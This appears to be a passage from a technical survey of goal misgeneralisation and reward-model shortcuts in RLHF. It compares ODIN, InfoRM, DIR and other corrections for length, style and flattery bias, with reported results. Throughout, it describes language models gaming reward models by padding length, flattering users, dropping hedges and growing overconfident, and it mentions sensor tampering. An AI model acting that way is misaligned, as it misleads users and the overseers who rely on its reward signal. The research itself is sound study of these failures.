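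In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to the video game of that name. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the standard agent often ran past it and kept jumping against the far wall.

The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward. The algorithm used the recorded images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct reward function, which gave the algorithm a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

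| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule, always moving right | 55.5 |
| Standard agent | 59.1 |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.4 |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.7 |

The ACE agent's gain of 12.6 points over the standard agent is encouraging, and the agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the experiment used one game with two known goals. Armstrong and colleagues say the method "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation", but this experiment does not establish that. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues also reported competitive results on a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, where a good reading may come from interference with the sensors instead of a good outcome.

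*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the agent in levels that distinguish the goals. It requires a reliable reward in those levels, whereas ACE needs only unlabelled observations and one human choice. If every situation available before deployment rewards both goals equally, neither this training nor a disagreement penalty can distinguish between them.

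## From 2024: reward models that separate quality from length and style

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Any shortcut in the reward model becomes part of the language model's training target. For example, if longer answers score higher, the language model learns to write longer answers.

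Let $r(x,a)$ be the score for answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\ln\sigma\big(r(x,a_w) - r(x,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. The loss is therefore the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier whose label $y$ records which answer won. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Barber–Agakov bound also applies here. If each pair appears in random order, $H(y) = \ln 2$, so the mutual information between the scores and the preference is at least $\ln 2$ minus the loss, in nats.

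Length is the best-studied shortcut. In the test pairs used in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time. Knowing which answer is longer therefore gives $\ln 2 - H(0.66) = 0.052$ nats of information about the preference, about a tenth of what thickness gives about digit class. But preferences are hard to predict, and an ordinary reward model was right on only 70.1% of the pairs, four points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Even a weak correlation can do harm, because the language model is trained to produce high-scoring answers, and these can move far from the data on which the correlation was measured.

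Agreement with the user and formatting can act as shortcuts too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such features by counting paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks.

Three methods add a term to the preference loss to discourage shortcuts. ODIN (Chen and colleagues) penalises correlation with length, *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compresses the features through a bottleneck, and DIR (Li and colleagues) penalises information about a labelled shortcut. In the table, $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens, $s$ is the compressed features, $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $b$ is a label for which answer is longer.

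| Method | Term for the label | Term for the shortcut | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches | $\mathrm{CE}(y;z_y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(c;z_c) + \lambda I(z_y;z_c)$ | MINE |
| ODIN | preference loss on $r_Q + r_L$ | $\lambda_L\big(\lvert\rho(r_Q,\ell)\rvert - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big)$ | correlation in the batch |
| InfoRM | preference loss | $\beta I(x;s)$ | divergence from a fixed Gaussian |
| DIR | preference loss | $\lambda I(\Delta h;b)$ | CLUB with a small classifier |

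### ODIN: a quality head and a length head

ODIN is the closest of the three to the two-branch design. Its reward model has two linear heads on the same features, one for a quality score $r_Q$ and one for a length score $r_L$, and the sum of the scores has to predict the preference. The penalty pushes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between quality score and length towards zero, and the correlation between length score and length towards one. A further term, $\lambda_O\lvert W_Q W_L^\top\rvert$, makes the weight vectors of the two heads orthogonal. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head.

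The heads predict the preference together, so the length head can account for the part that length explains, and the quality head does not have to predict the label alone. This eases the conflict between accuracy and independence that Funke and colleagues identified. The penalty is also a much weaker constraint than independence, since a quality score that peaked at medium length could have zero correlation with length.

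Chen and colleagues trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. A rank correlation between the model's scores and response length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell by less than one point.

| Accuracy (%) | All test pairs | Preferred answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
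| ODIN, quality head | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

The last two columns show that much of the dependence on length remained. When the rejected answer was longer, the quality head still picked it 54.6% of the time. Over all pairs, it picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labellers. If the rejected answer were longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the quality head's accuracy would be about 64%, only one point above the ordinary model's 63%.

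A correlation near zero is compatible with these figures because it pools answers to different prompts, while the preference loss compares answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the model's preferences between those answers nor the preference loss. A model can therefore cancel the pooled correlation by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that call for long ones. Such a shift would not change the language model that RLHF aims for either. Chen and colleagues' figures do not show whether this happened, but they show that the pooled correlation greatly overstates how much dependence ODIN removed.

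The language models trained against ODIN nevertheless improved. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's, then plotted the score against average answer length for many training settings. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN models scored higher than the best models trained against the ordinary reward model, with both training algorithms tested. In a small study with eight students as raters, people also preferred the ODIN models' answers when average lengths were similar. Scores on four standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a gain of about two points over Vicuna on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

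### InfoRM: a bottleneck without shortcut labels

Miao and colleagues maximise

$$I(s;y) - \beta\, I(x;s\mid y),$$

where $x$ now stands for the prompt and both answers. The second term penalises information about the input beyond what the preference accounts for, which sounds like protection against shortcuts. But since the features depend only on the input, $I(x;s\mid y) = I(x;s) - I(s;y)$, and the objective equals

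$$(1+\beta)\,I(s;y) - \beta\, I(x;s).$$

This is the ordinary information bottleneck with different weights, and Miao and colleagues train it with the same variational bound as Alemi and colleagues. The method needs no annotation of length or style. It also has the weakness described earlier for scrawled digits. If annotators tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, an ideal bottleneck keeps information about length.

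Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a larger reward model replaced the human annotators. When they trained a language model with a standard reward model, its training score kept rising, but its simulated human score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels.

They then trained Vicuna-7B on real preferences for dialogue and summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the table gives InfoRM's win and loss percentages, with ties making up the rest. The KL penalty in the second row keeps the language model close to its starting point.

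| Opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Averaged reward models | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The reward model's own accuracy was almost unchanged on data like the training set (73.6% to 73.7% for helpfulness). On two datasets it was not trained on, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.6% (AlpacaEval) and from 40.6% to 46.9% (TruthfulQA). As evidence against length bias, Miao and colleagues report shorter answers on twelve datasets. This evidence is indirect because overoptimised models also tend to produce repetitive text, and preventing that would shorten answers even if the reward model still rewarded length.

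Developers could also watch for outliers in the compressed features and stop training early, because answers that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimised lay far from ordinary answers in the feature space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports the same separation using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely ordinary answers vary in each direction.

### DIR: a penalty on a labelled shortcut

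Li and colleagues specify the shortcut and penalise it directly. For length, they use a binary label $b$, which is 1 if the preferred answer is the longer one and 0 otherwise, because predicting an exact token count from the features would be hard. A two-layer classifier $q$ predicts $b$ from $\Delta h$ and provides the CLUB estimate. They multiply this estimate by $\lambda$ and add it to the preference loss.

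For a label with two values, this estimate takes a simple form. If $t(\Delta h)$ is the classifier's log-odds for $b = 1$, then $\ln q(b\mid\Delta h) = b\,t - \ln(1+e^t)$. The last term has the same average for matched and shuffled pairs, so it cancels and leaves

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}[b\,t] - \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(b,\,t(\Delta h)\big).$$

DIR penalises a covariance, much as ODIN does, but it uses a nonlinear function of the features, and training keeps updating that function. It can detect dependence that ODIN's correlation misses, to the extent that the small classifier has learned it. Like any CLUB estimate with a learned classifier, its penalty is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the mutual information.

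The algorithm also differs usefully from its derivation. Li and colleagues derive the penalty from the mutual information between predicted preference and $b$ over all pairs, but in training they always subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's, so every example has the same preference label. The penalty therefore measures dependence among examples with the same label, and minimizing it encourages the conditional independence of Funke and colleagues. This allows perfect prediction of preferences but requires equal accuracy whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter.

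At the recommended $\lambda = 1$, DIR is far from that target. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 80,000 preference pairs, the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Accuracy was 47.9% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style and 88.9% on pairs where the better answer did. At $\lambda = 10$ these accuracies were much closer, at 64.4% and 74.9%, and overall RM-Bench accuracy rose from 69.4% to 70.2%. But accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, dropped significantly, which Li and colleagues call over-correction.

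They next trained two language models against each reward model. In the table, PoE and ALBM are earlier reward models designed to resist length bias. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for every token. The last column is the win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, statistically corrected for length.

| Reward model | Nine benchmarks, Llama 3.1 (%) | Nine benchmarks, Llama 3 SFT (%) | AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 (%) |
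|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 62.8 | 55.7 | – |
| Skywork, no correction | 63.3 | 56.9 | 13.2 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 | – |
| PoE | 63.1 | 57.9 | 11.4 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 | 10.6 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 | 11.0 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 | 19.7 |

DIR has the highest figure in every column, and its answers on another test averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the original baseline. Most of its benchmark gain on Llama 3.1 comes from one trivia test, which rose from 32.6% to 55.9% and accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points. Most of the other reward models also raised that score by at least 14 points. InfoRM did no better than the model before RLHF, a much weaker result than in Miao and colleagues' own tests, though the tasks and models differed.

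Li and colleagues also planted other shortcuts, such as the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which they added to 40% of the training examples. In 70% of those, it appeared in the preferred answer. When they added the phrase to the worse answers in the test, accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model, 87.2% for InfoRM and 88.6% for DIR. With a combined penalty on length and flattery, accuracy was only 84.4%, so covering length as well weakened the protection against flattery.

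In another experiment, about 2% of the training pairs were falsely labelled in favour of bold text or lists. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of an identical answer 89.0% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51.2%. Deleting the biased pairs worked equally well against the shortcut, at 49.0%, but gave lower accuracy on RewardBench than DIR. That gap is surprisingly large given how few pairs were deleted.

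### Simple length corrections

The length penalty is the obvious alternative to these methods because it needs no change to the reward model. Chen and colleagues found that it improved the trade-off between score and length, but less than ODIN did. Li and colleagues' comparison is less informative because they used only one penalty weight, and a different one might have done better.

They also added DIR's penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Llama 3.1, DIR had the highest win rate against the starting model, at 49.1%, compared with 46.6% for an existing length-controlled version of DPO and 44.1% for plain DPO. All three win rates were below 50%, and answer lengths were nearly the same.

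Length bias can also be reduced without a mutual-information estimate or a second head. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between a reward model's average features for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers. They then removed the direction of this difference from every answer's features. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

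*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the score from a sparse set of non-negative factors and reports that length correlation fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on the hard part of RM-Bench. This reduction is larger than DIR's, but the two papers used different models and parts of the benchmark. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses the two-branch idea again, with one set of factors for what determines the true reward and another for attributes such as length and style.

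Length can also affect the last stage, when the language model trains against the reward. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a length-control method that beat two others on Arena-Hard after a correction for answer length. It scored almost as well as training on quality alone, so at best it shortened answers without much loss of quality.

### When length is part of quality

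A digit's thickness doesn't indicate which digit it is, but a longer answer may be better because it explains more. Preference data alone cannot show whether annotators liked the extra explanation or just the extra words. A method that removes all dependence on length therefore risks removing some information about quality too. ODIN's error rate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer rose from 13.2% to 17.6%, and some of those answers presumably needed the extra length.

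Fein and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, where they could change an answer's length without changing its correctness. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Removing the length direction significantly reduced both biases.

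The same linear method failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Wrong suggestions are a harder test than the fixed phrase that Li and colleagues planted, which a classifier can detect without judging whether the user is right.

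### When another shortcut takes over

Penalising length can also make a language model exploit another bias in the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a current reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to length. They used four random seeds for each penalty weight.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
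|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their levels before RLHF, so RLHF itself was not the cause.

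The rise in confidence probably comes from less hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen an answer, and reward models already score answers lower for including them. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty further reduces the reward for including the phrase. The drop in the answers' accuracy is harder to attribute, because shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

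Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a preference for short answers could encourage flattery. In their training run, however, flattery did not increase significantly.

They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another shortcut or removes real quality, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model and test answers the same and changes only the language model that RLHF starts from. Depending on that starting model, the same correction succeeds, shifts the bias or lowers quality.

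A re-test of an earlier correction shows how this can happen. The correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The pooled correlation did not reveal this, and it can miss the same problem in ODIN.

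Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers the trained language model produces, starting from at least two different language models. They surveyed 30 published methods, including ODIN, and none of the papers gave enough information to rule out a shift to another shortcut. Even the recommended checks cover only the features someone chose to measure.
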